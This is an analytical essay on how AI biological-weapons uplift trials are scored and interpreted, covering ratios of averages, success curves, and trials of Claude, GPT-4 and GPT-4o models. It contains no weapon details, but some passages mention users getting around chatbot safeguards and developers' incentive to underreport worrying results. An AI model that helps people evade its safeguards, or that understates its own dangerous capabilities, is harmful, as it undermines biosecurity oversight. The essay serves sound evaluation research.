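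The lower level, a ratio of 2.8, did work. It corresponded to an average score of 70%, and Opus 4 came within 7 points of it, at 63%. But this level also depends on the control arm's score. If the control average had been 20%, the level would have been 56%, and Opus 4 would have exceeded it by 7 points. If the control average had been 36%, the level would have been 101%, and every possible model would have counted as an acceptable risk. Control arms are likely to improve as search engines build in more AI, so a fixed ratio becomes harder to exceed even if the model is just as helpful to an attacker.

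### Why ratios of averages are unstable

An error in the control average has a large effect on the ratio because the control average is the smaller number and the denominator. Suppose the control arm had ten people. If one of them had scored 25 points lower, the control average would have dropped to 22.5%, and the ratio for Opus 4 would have risen from 2.53 to exactly 2.8 without any change in the model. The difference between the averages would have risen only from 38 points to 40.5.

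A confidence interval gives a better idea of how uncertain the ratio is. If the plus-or-minus figures are SDs, then with nine people in each arm, the 95% interval for Opus 4's ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.8. If they are standard errors or confidence limits, the interval is wider. The interval includes the acceptable level of 2.8, so the trial couldn't show that the true ratio was below that level, although the measured ratio was. For Sonnet 4, the interval under the same SD assumption runs from about 1.1 to 2.6, entirely below 2.8. The system card gives no such intervals and only calls Opus 4's result too close to rule out the need for ASL-3, but the intervals support treating the two models differently.

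The ratio also depends on how many easy points the rubric contains. If Deloitte had added ten percentage points' worth of items that everybody gets right, the averages would have been 35% and 73%, and the ratio would have fallen to 2.1. If it had removed ten points that everybody was getting, the averages would have been 15% and 53%, and the ratio would have risen to 3.5. The difference between the averages is 38 points in all three cases. A cut-off of 2.8 means little without the rubric. A team that revises its rubric has to grade the old plans again before it can compare models, as Deloitte did for Sonnet 3.7.

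None of this is an argument against averages themselves. The difference between the two averages for Opus 4 has a 95% interval of roughly 25 to 51 points, which is wide but well above zero. Researchers who keep the average score as the main result would do better to use this difference, report both averages with it, and set the cut-off in points.

### Epoch AI's criticism and the case for an early signal

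Even a precise average may be a poor guide to danger. Ho and Berg, writing for the research group Epoch AI, examined the biological risk tests of eight AI developers and concluded that they don't provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They objected that Anthropic had not explained where its trial's decision levels came from or what range of scores was possible, and had not published the rubric. Outsiders therefore can't tell what a plan scoring 63%, the result with Opus 4, contains or lacks.

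Some of this secrecy is justified because a detailed rubric for a weapons plan would be useful to an attacker. Ho and Berg accept this, but note that revealing the range of possible scores poses little danger. They also point out that developers have an incentive to test weakly or underreport, since a worrying result creates extra work for them, and suggest that tests by outside bodies may deserve more trust.

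Their other criticism applies to written plans in general. Sceptics about AI and biological weapons mostly think the obstacles are physical, namely skills that people only learn by doing and laboratories that are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. A written plan barely tests those skills and only partly tests the ability to acquire a laboratory. Publishing the rubric or recruiting more people wouldn't fix this. A trial with 500 people per arm would measure the average score very precisely but wouldn't show how much the score matters.

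Yet Ho and Berg thought that Anthropic was largely justified in activating the stronger protections. The tests left it plausible that the model could help amateurs, and neither Anthropic nor Ho and Berg could rule it out. A developer has to decide which safeguards to release a model with even when the evidence is too weak to show whether the model is dangerous.

The case for the average score is that precautionary decisions need early warning. Waiting for participants to succeed gives little warning, and a small trial may miss successes even when a model makes them possible. False alarms do harm too, such as blocking questions from legitimate biologists, but much less than missing a real danger. So it makes sense to act on a measure that moves before anyone succeeds, even if it sometimes rises when the danger hasn't. Anthropic defended its trial along these lines in September 2025. It called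 text-based trials imperfect proxies but said its results showed clearer warning signs than a 2023 experiment with a similar design, which had found no statistically significant difference between plans written with language models and those written with only the internet.

Anthropic had other evidence besides the average. On one of two long automated virology tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.83, above the 0.80 threshold Anthropic had set for requiring ASL-3, and on the other it scored 0.72. Experts who probed the model reported substantially higher risk in certain parts of the process. However, on a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat experts on 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 had. Given these mixed results, Anthropic said only that it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed the stronger safeguards, and it called the decision precautionary and provisional.

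A rule of this kind works only if the developer accounts for the uncertainty. Opus 4 passes on the measured ratio alone, because 2.53 is below 2.8, but it fails if the developer uses the interval. Using the interval makes it harder to declare a model safe after a smaller trial. This is desirable, because otherwise a developer could get a reassuring answer by recruiting fewer people.

As an early signal, the average score doesn't show how close models are to success. At an average of 63%, success could be one model away or several, and scores might keep rising for years while the same critical errors stay in every plan. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* observes that developers already make many decisions before a model has clearly passed a capability threshold. It proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on whether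 a model reduces specific bottlenecks. I think these levels would be more informative than an overall average, which can rise without any bottleneck going away. But they would need a measure for each bottleneck, and in a small trial those measures would probably have to be scores too.

### Where the judgement on known weapons stands in 2026

Anthropic treats its leading models as if they have CB-1 capabilities, which concern known weapons, but it still doesn't claim to have established that they do. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) says it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold. Anthropic says it assumes so because the model offered specific, actionable information, enough to save even experts substantial time, and could combine knowledge from different fields.

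The same document shows that the success count had barely changed. In one trial, five teams of three people developed scenarios for a catastrophic biological attack with Mythos 5. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Zero successes among five teams is compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%, so this result is hardly reassuring. But it means that in 2026, as in 2025, Anthropic chose strong protections without having seen a complete plan in these trials.

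In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 repeated that certainty was difficult and said the company had "conservatively treated" earlier models as having CB-1 capabilities. It treated the new model the same way because that model was generally more capable. The protections include real-time automated filters, limits on who can get exemptions from them, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic believes these make the catastrophic risk from known weapons low but not negligible. It also says that once the safeguards for a threshold are in place, it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed it.

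Anthropic has since extended the precaution beyond its largest models. Sonnet 4 stayed under the weaker standard in 2025, but Anthropic released its successor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, with the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5, again treating it as having CB-1 capabilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes strong biology safeguards on Fable 5.2, which is open to everyone. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2.

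The argument about numbers now concerns CB-2, the threshold for new kinds of weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the latest model had not crossed it, but complained that Anthropic had not said what higher number would have counted as crossing. Mowshowitz also doubted that the company's methods would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance, since each model so far had improved only modestly on the last. That is a problem for using the average score as an early signal, because the average gives a warning only if it rises noticeably before people start to succeed.

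## The case for estimating a success curve

Anyone who averages scores or counts successes is already assuming something about how a score relates to real success. The third approach is to write that assumption down as a success curve, *g*(*s*), the probability of real success at score *s*. The average of *g*(*s*) over the participants in an arm is that arm's expected success rate, and the uplift is the difference between the arms:

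uplift = (average of *g*(*s*) in the AI arm) − (average of *g*(*s*) in the control arm)

The other two summaries are special cases of this. If *g* is a straight line that rises by *m* per point, the uplift is *m* times the mean score gain, so the averages are enough. If *g* is a step, flat on either side of the threshold, the uplift is proportional to the risk difference, as in the case for counting successes. With any other shape, the mean and the count can each rank two models in the wrong order.

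Neither a straight line nor a step is a very plausible success curve for a weapons plan. A straight line implies that improving a hopeless plan from 5 to 15 adds as much danger as improving a good one from 80 to 90. A step at 80 implies that improving a plan from 0 to 79 adds no danger until it gains one more point.

### Two curves with opposite answers

A common S-shaped choice is the logistic curve:

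*g*(*s*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s* − *c*)/*w*))

Here *c* is the centre, the score at which the chance of success is 50%, and *w* is the width. The chance of success rises from 12% to 88% over four widths, so a larger width means a flatter curve. Suppose the centre is 90, and compare a person whose score rises from 25 to 55 with a person whose score rises from 85 to 88.

| Width of the curve | Added chance of success, 25 to 55 | Added chance of success, 85 to 88 |
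|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 percentage points | 13.2 percentage points |
| 10 | 2.8 | 7.3 |
| 13 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 3.7 |

The 3-point gain is worth more than a hundred times as much as the 30-point gain with a width of 5, but a third as much with a width of 20. The order switches at a width of 13.

The same thing happens with whole groups. In the earlier example of ten people and two models, Model X raised nearly everyone's score and Model Y took two people over the threshold of 80. With a curve centred on 80 and a width of 5, Model X adds 2.7 percentage points to the expected success rate and Model Y adds 7.8. With a width of 20, Model X adds 12.1 points and Model Y only 2.3. The two models add the same amount at a width of just under 8, so Model Y is more dangerous only if the curve is fairly steep. People who disagree about whether to use averages or counts are therefore mostly disagreeing,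 often implicitly, about how steep the curve is.

Converting scores into an expected success rate requires each person's score, because the average chance of success across a group can differ from the chance at the group's average score. For example, two people who score 25 and 85 have an average score of 55. On a success curve with a centre of 90 and a width of 5, their average chance of success is 13%, but the chance at a score of 55 is 0.1%. Readers therefore can't calculate an expected success rate from a report that gives only each arm's mean score.

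### What changes the steepness

Repeated attempts make low scores more dangerous. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Strictly speaking, this moves the curve more than it flattens it. With a centre of 90 and a width of 5, ten attempts bring the score that gives an even chance of success down to about 77. Around the old centre, the curve is then nearly flat because people there would almost certainly succeed anyway. The gain from 85 to 88 adds 3.8 percentage points over ten attempts, compared with 13.2 for one attempt, while the gain from 25 to 55 now adds 0.9. With 14 attempts, the larger gain at the bottom is worth more. (With only two attempts, the gain from 85 to 88 becomes *more* valuable, at 17.6 points.)

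Real attempts aren't independent. Someone who failed because they misunderstood the task may fail the same way ten times, and a failed attempt may use up money or attract the police. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes one way to collect evidence on this dependence. Participants who failed at any point in a three-day process could start again, and the pilot recorded first and second attempts separately.

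People also differ in how long they keep trying. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated this from past terrorist cases, a survey of experts and forecasters, and other sources. Of would-be attackers willing to spend a month on an attempt, about a third would continue for three months, 8% for a year and 4% for two years, though these estimates are very uncertain. Each level of persistence gives a different curve, and averaging over curves with different centres produces a flatter one.

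Alternative routes raise the chance of success, as repeated attempts do. If three independent routes each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 49%. Anterola and colleagues point out that two stages of their biological attack model have several possible routes, so a calculation that allows only one route at each stage understates the chance of success.

Outside help flattens the curve because some people with poor plans will find someone who can fix the plan and others won't. Luck also flattens it if a weakness in a plan matters only some of the time. But luck unrelated to the plan only lowers the curve. If half of all attempts fail for unrelated reasons, every score gain adds half as much to the chance of success, and the order of the gains stays the same.

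Grader error also flattens the success curve. Suppose a plan works whenever its true quality is at least 90, but graders' errors have an SD of 5 points. If true quality is spread evenly around that threshold, a plan with a recorded score of 85 has a 16% chance of working and one with a recorded score of 95 has an 84% chance. The chance of success then rises gradually with recorded score, roughly following a logistic curve with a width of 3, instead of jumping from 0% to 100% at 90. Reaching the table's switching width of 13 would take a combined SD of about 22 points from grading, luck and differences in outside help. That is a lot of noise on a 100-point scale, but it is possible when written plans stand in for months of practical work.

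The effect is the opposite when a task has several steps that must all work. Success then depends on a product of probabilities, so improving one step adds little to the overall chance until the others are likely to work too. Anterola and colleagues expect AI to help most with the stages that depend on information. Even a very large improvement there may hardly change the overall chance of success while the physical stages remain unlikely to work. They describe this reassurance as temporary because laboratory automation and biological design tools are already lowering the physical barriers.

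A rough check on very flat curves is also possible, by looking at the chance of success they give for a score of zero. A logistic curve with a centre of 90 and a width of 20 gives a 1.1% chance at zero and 3.7% at 25. It's hard to believe that an empty plan works one time in ninety. A curve can be gradual near its centre and still fall to almost nothing at the bottom, and the shape at the bottom matters most for novices with low scores.

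### Where published curves come from

In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into real uplift, and that its best estimates "rely on a probabilistic model". So Anthropic, whose trial provides the best argument for averages, was also using a conversion of this kind. The system card does not describe the model, so outsiders cannot tell how steep a curve Anthropic had in mind.

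The research organisation SaferAI has published success curves, mainly for cyberattacks. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot with cybersecurity experts. The horizontal axis of their curve is the AI model's ability rather than the score of a person's plan. They measure ability by the hardest task the model can solve in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The vertical axis is the probability that a criminal group succeeds in creating and deploying malware.

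The experts saw five tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. They started from a 25% chance of success without AI, a figure from professional forecasters. For each task, they estimated the chance of success with an AI that could solve that task but nothing harder, then discussed their answers and revised them. The researchers fitted a curve through the revised estimates. It gave a 30% to 35% chance with the models of the time and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve nearly everything in the set.

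That last range was wide largely because the two discussion groups disagreed. On the easiest task, all seven experts ended up between 25.5% and 30%. On the fourth task, the three remaining answers in one group were 55% to 60%, and both answers in the other were 33%. The first group thought many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot, while the second thought self-contained puzzles reveal little about messy real operations. The experts had all seen the same tasks, so a more precise test score would not have settled the disagreement.

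*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) turned the pilot into a full procedure. Experts estimate each step of an attack at about five levels of AI ability, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. The researchers interpolate between the levels, then multiply the probabilities of steps that must all succeed. Where an attack has alternative routes, they calculate the probability that at least one succeeds. They run thousands of random draws to see how uncertainty in the inputs affects the result. One risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

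Righetti, of the non-profit GovAI, starts instead from a trial result that is already a success rate. Suppose a laboratory trial found that AI enabled an additional 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to complete a demanding virology task. Suppose also that AI could help them produce satisfactory attack plans. Righetti estimates that, without new safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) reviewed the work, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

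Righetti's 90% ranges are 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI and 0.15% to 13% with it. The increase is less uncertain than the heavy overlap between these ranges suggests. Much of the uncertainty comes from factors common to both cases, such as how likely an attack is to spread, which move both figures up or down together.

### Is this just guesswork?

One objection is that a success curve turns guesses into a number that looks like a measurement. In the pilot, for example, only seven experts answered throughout, and the researchers excluded two of them for misreading the question. Some participants also felt pulled to raise their estimate each time because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

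Larger exercises have the same problem. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine risk models and recruited nine experts for one of them. The experts' estimates of uplift varied more as the tasks got harder, so the curve was least certain for the most capable models. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

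Using language models as simulated experts makes the process cheaper but may worsen the false precision. In the same study, the simulated experts' estimates were less uncertain than those of the human experts, especially at high levels of AI ability. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which tests this substitution, mentions an earlier exercise in which simulated ratings correlated only moderately with human ones and were biased upwards.

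The objection is even stronger for biology. Criminals attack computers constantly, so a wrong estimate about cyberattacks will eventually conflict with the data. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that Anterola and colleagues call the probabilities in such a model "structured expert priors", which nobody can check against outcomes. The lack of recent attacks sets an upper bound on the total risk, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues note, but it doesn't constrain the curve much, since there may have been few attacks because few people tried.

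The curve may also differ between the arms. Fluent text can inflate the AI arm's scores, which would lower the chance of success at a given score. But a real attacker would still have the model when the plan went wrong, which would raise that chance. An expert who draws a single curve for both arms has to assume that these effects are small or cancel out.

Defenders of the approach can reply that developers have to guess at the curve even if they never draw it. A developer that sets a cut-off for an average or a success count has to decide how much danger that result represents. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection treats its small trial as one piece of evidence, not a standalone measure of real-world ability. This is sensible, but decision-makers then convert scores to danger in their heads, where outsiders can't examine the reasoning.

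Published numbers also show where experts disagree. Without them, both groups in the pilot might have agreed that a strong model would provide "meaningful" help, even though one group's estimates were nearly twice the other's. Numerical predictions can also be checked against results, and SaferAI's researchers hope to do this by registering predictions before cyber uplift trials begin. In a small test of expert judgement, they secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities that a reviewer was checking, and the reviewer objected to all three. That is encouraging, but it was one person checking estimates for attacks without AI, in a field with plenty of data. For biology, a laboratory trial could test predictions about individual steps, but not about a whole attack.

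The direction of the result often doesn't depend on the exact curve. An analyst can check this by sorting the scores in each arm from lowest to highest and comparing them rank by rank. If one arm is ahead at every rank, every curve that rises with the score gives it the higher expected success rate. In the ten-person example, Model X's scores are higher than the internet-only scores at every rank, so the model adds some danger on any such curve, even though the success count was zero for both arms. Model X is ahead of Model Y at the lowest eight ranks and behind at the top two, so the order of the two models depends on how steep the curve is. An analyst who can't justify a single curve can still calculate the uplift for a steep one and a shallow one, and needs the experts mainly when the two lead to different conclusions.

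## Which participants are close to the threshold

When the success curve is steep, new successes come mainly from people just below the threshold, so the danger a model adds depends on whom it helps. Trained biologists are presumably closer to the threshold than students, so a model that helped both groups equally would presumably move more biologists past it. Testing this requires a trial that recruits people at more than one skill level and reports the number of high scores as well as the mean score.

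OpenAI's January 2024 trial of GPT-4 reported both mean score gains and how many participants crossed a threshold. The model is long out of date, but the trial still shows how hard it is to find out who is near the threshold.

### Two groups and two analyses

OpenAI randomly gave GPT-4 access to 25 of its 50 biologists and 25 of its 50 students. Specialists at the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote five tasks, one for each stage of an attack (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release). Every participant did all five in random order. Each task concerned a different process and a different biological agent, so nobody could combine the answers into a single plan.

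Graders scored each answer out of 10 for accuracy (whether it included all the key steps) and out of 10 for completeness (whether it gave the details needed to carry them out).

| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| People with GPT-4 / without | 25 / 25 | 25 / 25 |
| Version of GPT-4 | Research-only, no refusals | Standard |
| Mean gain in accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Mean gain in completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |
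| Conversations with an apparent refusal or error | about 1% | about 10% |

GPT-4 had no clear effect on how innovative the answers were, how long the tasks took or how hard participants found them. OpenAI was cautious about the gain in completeness because language models produce a lot of text, whereas someone searching the web may find a detail and not record it.

The experts' average accuracy rose three and a half times as much as the students'. OpenAI also counted high scores, with 8 as the main pass mark, and compared the two arms on each task using Barnard's exact test, which suits small counts. The test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if both arms had the same true pass rate, using the rate that makes this probability highest. OpenAI also compared the arms on how many of the five tasks each person passed.

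More people reached 8 with GPT-4 than without it on almost every task. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the effect on the experts' total number of passes was moderately large at pass marks of both 7 and 8. Very few people scored 9 or 10 on any task except ideation, so the trial was least informative about the highest scores, which mattered most.

### One expert against four

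The pass-or-fail analysis had few passes to compare. On the formulation task, for example, one of the 25 experts without GPT-4 passed, compared with four of the 25 with GPT-4. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who published a critique of the trial in February 2024, described this as experts being four times more likely to succeed with GPT-4, although a pass meant a score of 8.

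The increase is 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to +31. A one-sided Barnard's test gives a *p*-value of about 0.12, so a difference at least this large in GPT-4's favor could arise up to about 12% of the time if the model had no effect. The trial would have needed about 94 experts per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 4% to 16%. With 25 per arm, it had that chance only if GPT-4 raised the pass rate from 4% to about 33%. Marcus also picked this task after seeing the results, so a fourfold ratio is less surprising than it would be for a task chosen in advance.

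Still, a rise of this size would be serious if it were real, especially if it applied to every stage. If it did, and if the stages were independent and an attacker had to pass all five, the chance of passing them all would rise about a thousandfold, from 0.04⁵ (about one in 10 million) to 0.16⁵ (about one in 10,000), which is still very small. The stages are not actually independent, because someone who is good at one is probably good at others, so both probabilities are higher than this. OpenAI's totals don't show how likely one person is to pass all five tasks, because the average number of passes is the same whether five people pass one task each or one person passes all five.

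### Did experts gain more because they were experts?

Marcus concluded from the pass counts that non-experts are less of a worry, because few of them "get over the hump", while the model does seem to help experts. This fits the idea that a model is most dangerous when used by people who already know a lot. But the trial can't establish this idea, because the experts and the students used different versions of GPT-4.

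The versions differed in more than refusals. OpenAI read a sample of conversations and found that the research-only version wrote longer lists (18 items against 10 in one example), gave more numbers and would cite sources, some of them invented. Longer lists could easily raise scores on a rubric that gives points for including steps.

Refusals alone probably don't explain the whole gap. A text search found signs of a refusal, or in a few cases a technical fault, in 30 of the students' conversations. The 25 students with GPT-4 wrote about 125 answers. Even if each of those 30 conversations lowered the score of a different answer, the average loss would have to be about 2.6 points to account for the 0.63-point difference between the two groups' gains. Time spent trying to get around the safeguards doesn't seem to have been decisive either. The students' median finishing time was 3.16 hours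 of the five available, close to the experts' 3.03, and only two of the 100 participants failed to finish. However, a text search can't detect questions that students never asked because they expected a refusal.

OpenAI also monitored the experts in person at a secure site and confiscated their phones, but did not do this with the students. About half the students used language models every day outside the trial, whereas very few of the experts did. If some students in the control arm broke the rules and used a chatbot, the measured gain for students would be too small. The gap between the students' and experts' gains may also be partly due to chance. With 25 people per arm, each gain is uncertain, and the difference between them is about 1.4 times as uncertain as either.

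The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25, so they were not typical beginners. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing them with the experts.

On magnification and formulation, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts without it, but only one of those 25 experts reached 8 on formulation. If the average expert is well short of the threshold, a student who matches that average is too. Whether a gain like this matters depends on how many students were already above their group's average, which a comparison of averages doesn't show.

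### The dispute over multiple tests

Most of the public argument about the trial concerned statistical significance. OpenAI ran a separate test for every measure, task and group. With so many tests, some will look significant by luck, so OpenAI applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% limit by the number of tests. Correcting for only the ten comparisons of accuracy (five tasks in two groups) would lower the limit to 0.5%. No difference met the corrected limit, but OpenAI said in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure and so needed no correction.

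Marcus argued that the correction was the wrong choice because it is meant for studies in which researchers try many unrelated comparisons and report whichever one works. This trial had an obvious question from the start, whether people are more accurate with a language model. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described the same objection and likewise noted that the result would have been significant without the correction.

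The correction cuts the risk of a false alarm on each test from 5% to 0.5%, but it also raises the chance of missing a real effect. Suppose GPT-4 adds half a standard deviation to scores on one task. With 25 people per arm, a one-sided test would miss this effect about 45% of the time with the 5% limit and about 79% of the time with the 0.5% limit.

Accepting more false negatives to avoid false positives is a poor trade for a safety test. OpenAI wanted the trial to work as a "tripwire" that gives early warning of a dangerous model, and it noted that most statistical methods aim to prevent false positives, while in this field false negatives are "potentially much more costly". But keeping all ten tests without the correction would produce too many false positives. If the tests were independent and the model had no effect, at least one would come out significant 40% of the time. A single test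 of total accuracy avoids both problems, provided the researchers choose it in advance. Marcus wanted a follow-up with more experts and a single preregistered test.

Marcus also made a cruder argument. The experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and the chance of five coin flips all coming up heads is one in 32. But the five results are not independent, because the same people did all five tasks. If the better biologists happened to be assigned to the GPT-4 arm, that arm would tend to lead on every task.

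Marcus's argument is stronger on the average score. The footnote makes it likely that GPT-4 improved accuracy, and a non-significant result from a small trial is not evidence that a model is harmless. Readers still took the result that way. A forum post from the time, titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, concluded that models did not yet have a strong effect on people's ability to make bioweapons. A later edit added Marcus's objection.

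None of this shows how many people came close to succeeding. The correction changes whether the result for total accuracy is significant, but the formulation count isn't significant even without it. Marcus criticized the pass-or-fail analysis, saying that the cut-off was arbitrary and that thresholds discard information. Yet he feared that a single malicious expert would succeed, and an average score can't show whether that has become more likely.

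### Low scores that are close to success

So far, "close to the threshold" has meant a score a little below it. But OpenAI's rule gives no credit for later steps after a missed early one, so the score is an unreliable measure of how close a participant is. As Walsh pointed out, someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right could score about the same as someone who knew nothing.

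Of these two people, the first might need only one correction to produce a nearly perfect answer, while the second needs to learn the whole subject. If a model catches the early mistake, the first person's score could jump from 3 to 9. The rule that new successes come from people just below the threshold assumes that people with similar scores gain similar amounts, and with this kind of rubric they might not. Counting only the people who score between 6 and 8 would then miss some of those a model could most easily help.

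A low score is right for judging whether such an answer would succeed as written, because an early error would stop the work. The score is misleading only for predicting who would succeed with a little help. Walsh suggested looking for patterns in which steps participants got wrong and why, which would distinguish an answer with one error from an answer with ten even if both scored 3.

A person's starting point also includes their skill with the model. Walsh described a study by the research institute RAND in which 15 teams of three wrote attack plans. All had internet access, and some also had a chatbot. None of the plans seemed likely to succeed. Partway through, RAND noticed that some teams were struggling with the chatbots' safety features and added a team that was very experienced with language models. Its average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams, and RAND concluded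 that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot.

This is only one team, added after the study had begun, and its members were also good at reading the academic literature on language models. OpenAI looked for a similar effect in its own trial and found that earlier experience with language models made no difference to accuracy, though it warned that the groups were too small for a firm conclusion. Experience may also have helped more in RAND's study because participants used the standard version, with its safeguards, while OpenAI's experts used the research-only GPT-4. If safeguards are the main obstacle, skill at getting around them matters a lot, and a trial without safeguards won't measure that skill.

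### Later trials

OpenAI's next trial, described in the *GPT‑4o System Card* (August 2024), fixed the main flaw in the comparison by randomly assigning both experts and novices to use the internet, GPT-4o or a research-only GPT-4o that did not refuse. Researchers can therefore compare experts and novices who used the same version of the model, and see how much the safeguards reduce the gain in each group. OpenAI reported pass rates instead of average scores. It concluded that GPT-4o did not add enough to reach the company's medium level of biological risk and rated the risk as low.

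For its later o1 model, OpenAI reused some of the human answers and had the model answer the questions alone. It tested o1 before adding safety measures. Each comparison paired an o1 answer with one of the three best answers from experts who had only the internet. The model's answers won 75% of the comparisons on accuracy, 69% on understanding and 80% on ease of execution.

Comparing with the best three answers is a sensible way to look at the top of the distribution, where near-threshold participants are. But a win rate is relative, so if the best human answers scored 5 out of 10, a model could win every comparison without reaching 8. Because nobody used the model to write an answer, the results also don't show whether a novice could recognise and use its good advice, or whether an expert would learn anything new from it.

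Benchmark scores have the same limitation. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that the model scored about 54% on a virology test without OpenAI's coding tool. That score measures the model's performance, which could mean a large gain for one user and none for another.

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* mentions investment in laboratory studies that test whether novices can complete harmless stand-in tasks. Such studies would show how far novices are from finishing practical work, but not how many trained people would cross the threshold with a model's help.

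In a small chemistry trial described in the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic gave the model to seven chemists with PhDs and gave a control group of three others only the internet. Anthropic describes the participants as non-experts, because a doctorate in chemistry doesn't make someone a specialist in chemical weapons. It reports significant uplift over the control group. The participants mostly rated the help as moderate, meaning that the model had substituted for expertise they lacked.

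A trial this small provides very little evidence about crossing a threshold. If none of the three people in the control arm succeeded, at least six of the seven with the model would have to succeed for the difference to be significant under Fisher's exact test. From this trial and its expert red teaming in chemistry, Anthropic concluded that the model was more useful to people with more expertise and to those who were better at getting answers out of it. This was an overall judgement by the people running the tests, not a measured difference between two gains. OpenAI saw the same pattern in 2024, but refusals are a less likely explanation here because participants used a version of the model with its safeguards removed.

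Experts' own ratings are harder to interpret because they depend on what the rater already knows. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked red-teamers to rate uplift from 0 to 4. Biologists gave a median of 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third rated its uplift 0. Advice that adds nothing for a leading chemist could still supply knowledge that someone slightly less expert lacks.

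### Generalists against specialists in 2026

Recent evidence about starting skill comes from two exercises on a defensive task, which the consultancy Frontier Design Group ran for Anthropic, one with Claude Mythos 5 and the other with Mythos 5.1. Each team paired a PhD biologist with an expert in using language models and had 16 hours to work out how to make a crop resistant to a hypothetical engineered disease. Some of the biologists specialised in plant disease, including two world-leading experts in the June exercise, and the others were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the plans.

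| | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist teams | 3 | 2 |
| Generalist teams | 3 | 3 |
| Result | Two generalist teams beat all three specialist teams | Specialist teams slightly ahead on average |
| Judgement about working without AI | Graders estimated 40 to 95 working days | Seven of nine participants called the task impossible |

With Mythos 5, the two leading generalist teams were ahead on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge, and called the exercise its strongest single piece of evidence that Mythos 5 might have CB-2 capabilities. It still concluded that the model fell short of that threshold, but said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

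Anthropic reports that graders could not reliably tell which plans made with Mythos 5.1 came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and got the highest innovation score of any team. Frontier Design Group thinks, and Anthropic agrees, that generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise and that specialists kept a modest edge because they could spot small technical problems and suggest alternatives.

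Very few teams took part. If all six teams in June had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. The change from generalists leading in June to specialists leading in September could easily be luck too, so it doesn't show that the newer model helps generalists less.

A bigger problem for measuring uplift is that neither exercise had an arm without AI. Write *G*₁ and *S*₁ for the average scores of generalists and specialists with the model, and *G*₀ and *S*₀ for what they would have scored without it. The difference between the two groups' gains is

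(*G*₁ − *G*₀) − (*S*₁ − *S*₀) = (*G*₁ − *S*₁) − (*G*₀ − *S*₀)

The exercises measured only *G*₁ − *S*₁, which was close to zero. If specialists would have led by 30 points without the model, generalists gained 30 points more than specialists did. If the two groups would have scored the same without the model, perhaps because 16 hours was too short for specialist knowledge to make much difference, they gained equally. Either case is consistent with Anthropic's results.

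The participants' and graders' opinions partly fill this gap. Seven of nine participants thought the task was impossible without the model. If they were right, *G*₀ and *S*₀ were both very low and the model helped everybody enormously. But people are not very reliable judges of what they would have done without a tool they have just used. In June, the graders estimated that teams could have produced the same work without AI in an average of 72.5 working days. If so, the model mainly saved time, and it took people across a threshold only because the exercise had a deadline. An attacker with no deadline might have crossed it without the model, more slowly. Saving three months is a different kind of help from making an impossible task possible, though it still matters because many would-be attackers give up within months.

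The exercises also didn't set a score at which a plan counts as a success, so they can't show that any team crossed a threshold. Teams with similar scores may even differ in how likely they are to cross one. Across its red teaming of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while other users carried them forward. Suppose a plan contains five subtle errors, each enough to make it fail. Someone who catches each error 90% of the time will catch all five 59% of the time, while someone who catches each error 60% of the time will catch all five only 8% of the time. A grader who deducts a few points per error would still give their plans fairly similar scores.

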